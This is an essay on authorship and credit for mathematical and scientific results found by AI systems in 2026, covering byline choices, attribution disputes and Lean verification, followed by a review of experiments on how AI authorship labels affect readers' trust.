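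Authors who support these archives may still want their papers on arXiv, which has a larger audience. In *ClawXiv*, Kornai (2026) designed an archive for research by people and AI together, then posted the design on arXiv under his name alone. According to a note, he used "a human-only byline for venue compatibility" and disclosed the AI's contribution in the text.

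## Who signs results that AI systems found

Kornai left an AI's name off his byline so that arXiv would accept his paper. In 2026 AI systems found some of the year's most important results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the people who published them had to decide whom to list as author. Some listed only themselves and credited the AI in the text. Two companies listed their own name, or their model's, as the author.

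### Human names, with the AI in the abstract

The classic 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had built theories on the assumption that nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992, a tiny saving that nonetheless refutes the assumption.

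Only their two names are on the byline. At the end of the abstract, they state that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, and that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. They take full responsibility for the paper. They add that Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In a footnote, they mention that they had once tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Readers can infer that the idea wasn't theirs but that they were well placed to judge it.

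This fits the journals' rules about as well as an AI-found result can, because two people did real work on the paper and will answer for it. Putting the credit in the abstract also helps, since indexes often copy abstracts but rarely acknowledgments.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song went further in November. They posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson, in his November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers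 describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

That candid disclosure does not appear in other papers' reference lists. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related problem, already cites the spanning-tree paper, and the reference shows three human names, a title and a date. The citing paper's own AI acknowledgment is much vaguer than the one by Khanna and his coauthors. It credits two versions of GPT Astra with having "assisted with the development of some proofs", which could mean a routine lemma or the central idea.

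### Company names and model names

OpenAI has named no human author on any result it has posted since May 2026, according to Konstantin Kakaes's weekly Quanta Magazine column, *Transformation*. It used only the name "OpenAI" to sign ten results in August, hundreds of papers on 6 October and three more later that month. A spokesperson said one paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI".

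ICMJE's rule on group names would require everyone covered by the company's name to have approved the paper, which is hard to believe of a technical proof. A company name gives readers somebody to complain to, with a reputation to lose, but they can't tell from it who at the company understood the argument, or whether anyone did. Google DeepMind has kept to the older custom of naming individuals. In October, dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* along with their academic coauthors.

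Claude is the only author named on *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (August 2026). Anthropic published the paper itself, so the byline did not need a journal's approval. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all of the function's zeros in a particular strip lie on a single line. These zeros, the points where the function equals zero, govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had already proved that at least five twelfths of the zeros in the strip, or about 41.7 percent, lie on the line. The paper raises that figure to two thirds, and to about 67.2 percent with a refinement.

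A note on the first page divides an author's usual duties. It assigns the argument and its verification to "the author", meaning Claude. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, "take responsibility for its communication". According to the acknowledgments, any remaining errors are Claude's.

Taken literally, this leaves nobody to answer for a gap in the proof, because Claude can't and the two mathematicians have accepted responsibility only for the presentation. In practice they would surely deal with a gap. They checked the argument independently, and Anthropic reports that they validated the paper and wrote a concise note on the proof for experts. After that work, they could have taken responsibility for the mathematics too, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did.

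### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge put his own name to a much bigger result when he announced a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis on his website. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a short letter but no paper, so the proof has no author line in the usual sense. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

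*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the letter, in which Alpöge writes that he believes he has, "working with Claude, discovered a proof". In August the AI was the author and Alpöge was one of its helpers, but in the letter he claims the discovery, with the AI as his partner.

His account is more specific about the division of labour than most AI statements. He says he and Claude combined two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His example is a chain of constructions called theta lifts. To handle a sum of length X, Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long, a suggestion he expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". This is still an enthusiastic account by one participant, who was working with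 his employer's product. For the August paper, readers can at least ask the people named in the acknowledgments for the full transcript of the session.

Others have divided the credit in different ways. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, calls it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulates him alone. Mowshowitz's title puts Claude first. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that Alpöge and Claude solved it jointly over months. The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers a little under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, though the two had worked on other mathematics before. The timeline begins with an announcement by OpenAI, so some of the credit for the proof may belong to work signed by a rival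 company.

### The Hsu paper

Stephen Hsu, a physicist and AI entrepreneur, announced that the journal *Physics Letters B* had published his article based on original work by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Peter Woit attacked the article on his blog (Woit, *Theoretical Physics Slop*). In the comments, Gary Ruben pointed out that the article acknowledged only peripheral uses of an LLM and did not say that an LLM had generated the research direction. Hsu had explained the LLM's main role in a separate paper. Ruben would have expected the omission to break the journal's rules. Woit replied that some people thought Hsu should have listed the LLM as a coauthor.

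If Ruben's description is right, people who read only the article would assume that the central idea was Hsu's. The announcement, however, said that an AI had produced original physics good enough for a peer-reviewed journal. It relied on the authority of peer review for this claim, but the article did not make the claim, and the referees may never have known that they were judging an AI's idea.

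The physics was also in dispute. Jonathan Oppenheim, another physicist, examined the article and, by Woit's account, realised after a while that it was nonsense. One commenter thought "nonsense" was too harsh and doubted that Oppenheim meant it. Another defended the word, arguing that the article claims to show one thing but uses a criterion for something else. Oppenheim warned of more papers that pass review "because they look technically correct". An AI byline would not have fixed the mistake, if there was one. But if the article had said plainly where the idea came from, referees would at least have known which step to suspect most.

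### Complaints about hidden human sources

Crediting an AI can also leave out people whose work it used. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 drew such complaints within days. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. He called this effectively plagiarism.

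Another result settles a long-standing question in group theory. OpenAI's paper shows that at least one group cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones. The key step combines ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom coauthored. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the earlier ideas in the paper, and he blamed the publicity instead. OpenAI had claimed in its press release that nobody had improved the main result on any of the ten problems in ten years or more.

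OpenAI has since made the wording of the release more accurate. That addresses Fournier-Facio's complaint but not Miller's, which is about the paper. A mathematician who had signed the sphere-packing proof would have had a personal reason to search for earlier work, because colleagues would remember the omission. Since the byline is "OpenAI", the whole company shares the embarrassment.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that human mathematicians have often stolen ideas too, sometimes unconsciously. A mathematician may forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover what a colleague said. Juhász compares this to an LLM with the conversation in its training data. He had in mind OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though he does not claim that this happened there and notes that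 OpenAI has denied it. He does not excuse poor attribution, but he wants critics to distinguish using a rival's ideas without credit from racing the rival to a proof.

The complaint about elliptic curves concerned the method used to find them. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), regretted that somebody had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to show that they exploited work by Elkies and by Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. Readers can check the curves without knowing about this earlier work, but they need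 to know about it to judge whether Claude had invented a way of finding such curves or taken a known one further.

Unpublished work is harder to trace. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. In CNN's October report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

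Anthropic said in the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. This rules out the most direct routes from Copenhagen to the discovery, but it does not address Mestre's own suspicion about how much the staff had steered the agents.

A paper signed by an AI can still credit the people whose work it builds on. Before Claude's August paper came out, an AI agent searched the literature for earlier versions of the argument. The acknowledgments name four mathematicians whose papers "supplied every analytic ingredient the argument uses", and one of them, Daniel Goldston, read the manuscript. Whoever signs a paper, this kind of credit depends on someone searching the literature and asking the right people.

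### What a computer-checked proof settles

Readers who cannot follow a proof normally have to trust its author and referees. They need much less trust if a program such as Lean has verified each step.

Two proofs announced on 20 November 2026 show the difference. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI on a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had found problems in it with AI models. Alpöge's proof had no readable text, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that his letter read as if "written by an insane person", but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, because Vakil posted the draft a year earlier than planned.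 Still, the mathematicians who vouched for his manuscript could not certify it the way the programs certified Alpöge's proof.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions for such proofs eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
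| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one |

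Programs can answer the last three questions, but people have to answer the first. That was easy here because mathematicians had agreed on a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it. New theorems usually have no agreed formal version in advance.

One of the Lean theorems for Claude's August paper has this form: for every margin ε, however small, there is a height beyond which

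(number of simple zeros on the line) ≥ (0.6725 − ε) × (number of all zeros),

where both counts cover heights from T to 2T, and a simple zero is one that counts only once. The theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but the two counts need definitions as well. If the first definition accidentally included zeros just off the line, Lean would verify the proof just as happily, and the theorem would say less than the title of the paper. Someone who knows number theory has to read the definitions, and readers look to the author line to learn who that was.

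A written proof can also differ from its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem may well be true, but anyone studying the written argument has to trust whoever signed it. Alpöge had no written proof, so this problem did not arise.

Lean cannot show whether a theorem is new. Miller's complaint would be just as strong if the sphere-packing proof passed all four tests. Lean also cannot establish priority, which depends on dates and on people's accounts of what they knew when. Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. A historian establishing priority would want to ask him about that constraint.

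Readers may also want an explanation. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranks AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, and proofs that exist only in Lean are the least digested. Aaronson expects the ideas behind the Riemann proof to take years to distil. Readers can normally ask a proof's author why it works, but even Alpöge may be able to explain only parts of this one.

### Whether prompting makes someone an author

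David Holmes, a coauthor of the Leiden Declaration, a mathematicians' statement on AI, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally "bundled together a lot of things". An author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions, and colleagues judged the author's ability by the result. Someone who types a known problem into an LLM and publishes the answer does not do all of this, and Holmes said an LLM cannot either.

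In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared, the mathematician Giovanni Mongardi compares someone who prompts an LLM, understands its answer and writes it up with someone who buys a finished paper, then perhaps rewrites it and learns its content. He writes that all mathematicians consider buying the paper unacceptable, while some accept using an LLM this way. He thinks it would be impossible to distinguish the two, and concludes that nobody can claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves them.

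The comparison between someone who buys a proof and someone who prompts an AI system for one is hard to fault on contribution. Both receive a complete proof and add only their understanding of it, so if that doesn't make the buyer an author, it doesn't make the prompter one either.

Buying a paper is wrong mainly because the buyer deceives readers and takes credit that belongs to the seller. Khanna and his coauthors deceived nobody, and an LLM has no career that losing credit could harm. Disclosing the LLM's role therefore removes most of what makes buying a paper objectionable, but it leaves open what the prompter can claim to have authored. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have a good answer, because they wrote a paper that explains, simplifies and extends an algorithm they say they did not find. But mathematicians usually read a name on a research paper as a claim to have proved the theorem,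 and hiring committees may do the same.

Mongardi's conclusion is also too sweeping, because people contribute very different amounts to results that AI systems find. According to Kakaes, OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. Alpöge, by contrast, chose the ideas that led to the Riemann proof.

Sumner's part in the August paper falls somewhere between. He told Claude to "resume your work on solving the Riemann Hypothesis" and urged it to believe in itself. In its appendix on the discovery, Claude records no mathematical idea of Sumner's and says it found the result by accident while working toward something else. But after Claude reached one half, Sumner asked whether it could improve the figure, and the search that followed produced two thirds. The acknowledgments call him "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", although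 he is not on the author line. He should be listed there if that description is accurate, but if it is only a courtesy, it resembles the gift authorship that journals have long tried to eliminate.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, observed that the model had used difficult mathematics by humans, but that the solution itself had not been credited to a human, "nor should it be in my view". The Leiden Declaration holds that credit belongs to people, because collective human labour lies behind whatever an AI produces. That labour is a good reason to cite Miller, Thom and Elkies, but a poor reason to credit whoever typed the prompt, who may have done none of it.

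The best argument for a human signature is that somebody still has to answer for a proof an AI produced from a prompt. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the byline "Contributed by". Contributors must also state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. This lets someone vouch for a proof without claiming to have found it. The "Contributed by" wording may soon be lost outside Hexagon, because a database with a field for authors but none for contributors will probably list the contributor as the author.

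## What experiments show about AI bylines and trust

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people react when they learn that an AI wrote what they are reading. Most used news stories, health messages or popular science, not research papers. On average, people trust a text slightly less when they think an AI wrote it. But some experiments found no loss of trust, and in one, an AI label made false health claims more believable.

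### The same text with a different author

In the usual design, everyone reads the same text and only the stated author differs. Researchers randomly assign people to see, for example, "written by staff writer" or "written by artificial intelligence", then ask them to rate what they read. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so a difference in average ratings too large to be luck must come from the attribution. This is true no matter who wrote the text, and in several of these experiments the attribution was false.

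Rating scales vary, so researchers often convert the difference into an effect size called d:

d = (average rating in one group − average rating in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If d is 0.2, a randomly chosen reader from the more trusting group will give a higher rating than one from the other group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the attribution made no difference.

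Results also depend on what readers rate. Message credibility is how accurate and believable readers find the text, while source credibility is how honest and competent they find its author or publisher. Persuasion differs from both, since readers may rate a text poorly and still change their minds.

### Losses of trust

Researchers use the term "disclosure penalty" for the loss of trust or esteem that follows when an author reveals AI use. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, tested for one with a science article by GPT-3 about the spread of wolves in Germany. One group of readers was told that an AI had written the article and another that a human journalist had, in both cases from the same sources. A byline and small picture below the article repeated this. In the last of four experiments, which had a sample large enough to detect a small effect, readers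 rated the article as slightly less credible with the AI byline and the AI as a less credible source than the journalist.

In *News bylines and perceived AI authorship* (2024), Jia, Appelman and colleagues tested five bylines on 269 people, who all read the same news story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame. The bylines named a staff writer alone, a staff writer with an AI "tool", AI "assistance" or AI "collaboration", or an AI alone. Mentioning AI lowered the credibility of the source and the author, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*.

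The readers were unsure what the bylines meant. Most thought that people had done the bulk of the work, whichever byline they saw. Even "staff writer" made them suspect some AI involvement, because no person's name was attached. The more AI involvement readers suspected, the less credible they found the story. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of bylines, because readers' suspicions were not randomly assigned. Some may have suspected that an AI wrote the story because they found it unconvincing.

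*Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts* (Matveev and Matveeva, 2026) found a much larger loss of trust. In the study, 183 Russian-speaking volunteers were given a short AI-written text on superconductors. The text ended with either no label, the label "AI-generated" or the label "AI-generated, human-edited". On a 7-point scale, average trust was 5.6 without a label and 4.1 with the "AI-generated" label, an effect size of 1.48. With the "AI-generated, human-edited" label, it was 5.4.

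Such a large effect from a few words in brackets needs replication before anyone relies on it. Matveev and Matveeva used only one text. The figures for their main comparison of trust are consistent, but some of their other figures are not. One table of comprehension results contains statistics that would require at least 208 participants.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts, ranging from an apology letter to an academic essay disputing a scientific theory, and rate the author. The researchers then told participants that an AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, which varied from 0 to 100, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the highlighting was random.

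Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, goodwill and likability fell further as the stated percentage rose. Disclosure was especially damaging to trust in personal letters. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. In 132 of 929 written comments, people complained about a mechanical or unnatural style, although the highlighted sentences came from the same model as all the others. The disclosure probably changed how the prose sounded to some of them.

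The method may have exaggerated the loss. Participants answered the same questions before and after learning about the AI, so they could have guessed that the researchers expected a change. They had also already formed an opinion of the author, and experiments on timing suggest that finding out at that point makes the loss larger.

Other experiments had similar results. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" among 547 people, both for messages that an AI had written and for those it had only helped to write. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes tests with newsrooms where disclosing AI use generally lowered trust in the story. People who answered a survey attached to a published story were especially distrustful, perhaps because those with strong feelings were more likely to respond. But trust also fell in randomised tests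 of similar disclosures.

The best guide to how much a machine byline usually lowers credibility is *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, a meta-analysis of 30 experiments by Wang and Huang. It found that attributing news to a machine slightly lowered its credibility. The attribution did not affect how people evaluated the news on average, though evaluations fell when the story was about politics or society.

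### Experiments that found no loss

In Henestrosa's first three wolf experiments, readers rated the article slightly higher when it was attributed to a human, but the difference could have been chance. Writing style mattered more, and readers found the article less credible when it used emotional and judgmental language, whoever had supposedly written it. Henestrosa had expected such language to hurt an AI's credibility more than a journalist's, but it did not.

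Readers may also dislike AI authorship without thinking worse of the text. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) reports that people rated news from journalists and from AI as similar in quality, but that these ratings did not determine whether they wanted to read it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that an AI label did not make messages about public policy less persuasive. It also notes that people's ratings of political messages are a poor guide to whether those messages change their minds. Disclosing AI use may therefore lower readers' opinion of an author without making the text less persuasive.

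These results are more compatible with the meta-analysis than they seem. An experiment needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and the aspartame experiment had about 54 readers per byline. If the true penalty is small, many experiments will miss it, and small experiments that do detect it will tend to overestimate it.

### Early labels and late discoveries

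Readers' trust can depend more on when they learn about the AI than on whether they do. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, Long (2025) showed 997 people news stories with different bylines. In his preliminary results, crediting an AI, alone or with a person, did not significantly change credibility, readability or usefulness compared with a human byline. But both the story and its source lost credibility when people found out afterwards that the use of AI had been concealed.

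*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, found the same pattern in a larger experiment on health messages. The researchers showed 1,500 American adults four real posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Some participants saw a label on each post saying that AI had generated or edited it. Others saw no mention of AI, or a denial that the CDC had used it. A final group saw unlabelled posts and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

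Disclosing AI use with a label from the start lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale (d ≈ 0.2). Participants who discovered the AI use later rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than those who saw the early label (d ≈ 0.35). They also learned that the CDC had chosen not to disclose it, so the larger loss may be a reaction to the concealment and have little to do with AI.

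The early label also reduced learning. Long and colleagues write that people who saw it retained 17 percent less, but this overstates the result. Their statistical model shows 17 percent lower odds of a correct answer, which would reduce the share of correct answers from about 79 percent, the overall average, to about 76 percent. Readers who dismiss a labelled message may still miss some of its content. Matveev and Matveeva found no loss of comprehension, but they put their label at the end of the text, after people had read it.

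### Machine learning experts reading abstracts

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose material is closest to a research paper. The researchers recruited 69 people with training in statistics or computer science, most of whom had written or reviewed machine learning papers. Each participant assessed abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT in three versions: the original, one edited by an LLM, and one written by an LLM from the full paper. The researchers told about half the participants which version they were reading, and the rest had to guess.

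The experts guessed no better than chance, choosing correctly in 35 of 98 cases. They mistook 20 of the 33 LLM-written abstracts for purely human work. One participant thought one LLM-written abstract was "written by a well educated researcher". But the experts also thought it fairly likely that an LLM had played some part in every kind of abstract, including those from before ChatGPT.

The participants rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2:

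| Version of the abstract | Average trust when readers had to guess | Average trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, LLM-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Disclosure barely changed trust in the LLM-written abstracts, while trust in those a person had written roughly doubled or more. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that openness itself may raise trust, but the experts may have been reassured mainly by learning that a person was involved. Neither interpretation is secure with so few participants, especially as the researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether disclosure changed it.

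Participants also chose a favourite after seeing all three versions of an abstract. Those who knew the authorship chose the LLM-edited version 55 percent of the time. Those who had to guess showed no clear preference, so the label seems to have attracted people more than the prose did. They were also less likely than chance to choose the version they had already examined closely, whoever had written it.

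The readers were unusually well disposed towards LLMs. All had used them, and 16 came from the researchers' own company. The LLM tested, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and much weaker than the models many researchers now use. Experts might find an abstract by a current model even harder to recognise, though they might also judge the label differently.

### When a label made false posts more credible

Most of these experiments used only accurate texts, so they cannot show whether an AI label helps readers reject an inaccurate one. A 2024 experiment in China tested both accurate and false claims. The researchers took topics from an official website that debunks rumours and had GPT-4 write posts in the style of Weibo, a social network similar to X. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumours, with each set split evenly between food safety and disease prevention.

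The survey software randomly added a red notice to some posts: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Each of the 433 participants rated the credibility of all eight posts from 1 to 5. The label made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They had thought it would encourage careful reading.

The following figures come from the researchers' statistical model. They show how many points each kind of post scored above or below a labelled accurate post:

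| | No label | AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |

Without a label, readers rated accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With a label, they no longer distinguished between the two. False posts scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers explain this by noting that people tend to think of machines as objective, so the label may have made false posts look factual and discouraged closer checking. They add that people think of machines as competent but cold, so readers who went on to consider how well a post explained its subject may have marked down the accurate ones.

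The evidence for this account is mixed. If the label works by suggesting objectivity, it should raise credibility less among people who distrust AI. This was true for the false food-safety posts, where the label raised credibility by 1.4 points among participants with fairly positive attitudes to AI and by 0.7 points among those with fairly negative attitudes. For the false posts about disease, attitudes made no significant difference. People with more negative attitudes also marked down accurate posts more heavily on both topics.

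The explanation for the accurate posts is harder to accept. A belief that machines are objective should make those posts more credible too. The explanation therefore depends on a second reaction that cancels this effect, and the researchers don't show why false posts in the same chatty style did not provoke it. Their account also implies that readers who cared more about a topic would respond differently because they would read more carefully, but participants' interest in the topic had no consistent effect. The researchers did not measure whether the label made posts seem more objective or colder, and they proposed the explanation after their predictions had failed.

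Uncertainty is a simpler explanation, but it can't be the whole one unless the accurate posts scored much lower in the main experiment than in an earlier test, where they all scored above 3.5 out of 5. If the label made people unsure, they would choose ratings near the middle of the scale, which would raise the ratings of false posts and lower those of accurate ones. The accurate posts would normally still be rated higher, unless both kinds ended up in the middle. Their ratings fell by only a fifth of a point, which isn't enough to bring them from above 3.5 to the middle.

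Each participant saw posts both with and without the notice, which may also have contributed to the effect, because the posts without it may have looked human by contrast. A startling health claim looks like gossip when it comes from an anonymous person, but might look like a summary of data when it comes from a machine. The effect might shrink if each participant saw only labelled or only unlabelled posts, since this contrast would disappear.

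Other features of the design limit what the result can tell us about research papers:

- The researchers used only four false posts, two per topic. The increase was more than a full point for food safety at average attitudes to AI, so it was probably less than half a point for disease prevention.
- They selected false posts that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5 in the earlier test. A plausible but flawed argument would start with a higher rating and have less room to rise.
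- Participants knew beforehand that some posts were false. They were probably more alert than people scrolling through Weibo, and might also have treated the notice as a clue.
- The notice presented AI use as something the platform had detected, whereas an author who openly credits an AI has volunteered the information.
- The posts had no usernames, likes or comments, so the notice had few other cues to compete with.

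The participants in the Chinese experiment were also mostly young and well educated, and the researchers suggest that Chinese readers are more optimistic about AI than Western ones. According to Long and colleagues' summary, AI labels consistently lowered trust in Altay and Gilardi's 2024 experiments on news headlines. The two results could differ because of culture, the topics or the wording of the label. The Chinese experiment is good evidence that a label can backfire, but it would need to be repeated with more posts to give strong evidence of how often this happens.

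### Why readers react as they do

People do see machines as objective, but that doesn't reliably make them trust what a machine writes. In one of Henestrosa's wolf experiments, readers credited the AI with more accuracy and objectivity than the journalist, and the gap widened after they read the article. Yet they found the article no more credible when they thought the AI had written it. Long and colleagues suggest that a reputation for neutrality may help only on divisive subjects, where people worry about human bias. Wang and Huang's meta-analysis gives little support to this, since machine authorship lowered evaluations of political and social news more than those of environmental news.

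Another explanation is that readers discount work that seems to have taken little effort. Steve Bien-Aimé, a coauthor of the aspartame research, told the University of Kansas that what mattered was "how much work they thought the human did". In a University of Michigan experiment on personal messages, people who knew a message was AI-generated described the sender as lazy and insincere. Lack of effort also came up in 103 of the comments Nakano and colleagues collected, mostly when the AI had supposedly written at least half the text.

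Part of the value of a personal message is the effort behind it, which shows that the sender cares. In a factual text, readers may care about effort mainly because it suggests that somebody checked the facts. One participant in Nakano and colleagues' study objected that it was unclear "whether the author has actually verified that information". Participants complained about credibility and expertise more often for explanatory and analytical texts than for letters, where they complained more about a lack of human feeling.

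This distinction may explain why experiments on label wording have had conflicting results. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that readers found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced" ones. Matveev and Matveeva found that adding "human-edited" restored trust. But Long and colleagues found that "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI".

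The label "human-edited" suggests that a person checked the machine's work, while "edited by AI" could mean that the machine decided the final text. Henestrosa's later experiments fit this interpretation. In one, a warning about AI's limitations made the author less credible if the AI had worked alone, but not if a human had checked and revised the text. Altay and Gilardi found that most people take an AI label to mean complete automation, and that the penalty disappeared when the researchers explained that the AI had played a limited part. Readers therefore seem to respond to what they think the human did, which they have to guess if the label doesn't specify it.

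The third proposed cause is suspicion of concealment, which the two experiments on late discovery support. It can operate only if readers know or suspect that an author has hidden something, and often they don't. In the Michigan experiment, people who heard nothing about authorship judged the sender as favourably as those who knew that a human had written the message. Long and colleagues found no clear benefit in denying AI use over not mentioning it, probably because few people had suspected any. Machine learning experts and readers of an anonymous "staff writer" byline were more suspicious.

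An author who discloses AI use immediately loses some esteem if readers object to low effort. Readers who object to concealment won't think less of an author until they find out about it, which is one reason many authors don't disclose their AI use.

### From news stories to research papers

None of these experiments put an AI's name in the author list of a research paper. Akpinar and colleagues used real research and knowledgeable readers, but they labelled abstracts and showed no author names. The news experiments used bylines, which are closer to an author list, but they mostly compared an AI with an unnamed staff writer or journalist. A byline such as "Ruiz, Berg and ChatGPT" also names human scientists. Readers might think less of them for relying on ChatGPT, or might treat ChatGPT as an extra expert who agrees with them.

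The penalty for low effort probably carries over in part to research papers, because their readers also want to know whether somebody checked the work. The reactions to apology letters probably do not carry over, since few people expect warmth from a research paper. Discovering late that an AI wrote the text could matter more in research than in news, because other researchers may already have built on the paper. Readers can have these reactions only if they recognise that the author is an AI, which they may not do if its name is Rachel So or C. Opus.

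The experiments also predate most of the results that AI systems produced in 2026. In 2024, "written by artificial intelligence" may have suggested a chatbot that made up references. On a mathematics paper today, the name Claude may remind readers of the 3SUM algorithm or of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with it. A name with that record could affect readers more like Vernon Smith's name on a finance paper than like the warning on a Weibo post, but experiments with a generic AI label can't show whether it does.

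A direct test could combine the finance experiment's method with the Chinese experiment's use of true and false claims. Researchers would prepare a sound and a flawed version of the same short paper. They would credit each version to "Ruiz and Berg", to "Ruiz, Berg and Claude" or to Ruiz, Berg and an unknown human, and ask each reader to rate one of the six combinations. The byline with the unknown human would show whether adding any name affects the ratings. The most important result would be the gap in ratings between the sound and the flawed paper under each byline. If adding the AI's name narrowed that gap, it would be making readers worse at judging the argument.

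With 390 readers per group, the test would need 2,340 people. It would need more to show convincingly that the AI name affected the flawed paper differently from the sound one. Finding that many qualified readers would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, because the finance journal's editor invited even more people to review a single paper.

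## How an AI name can lend authority to a weak argument

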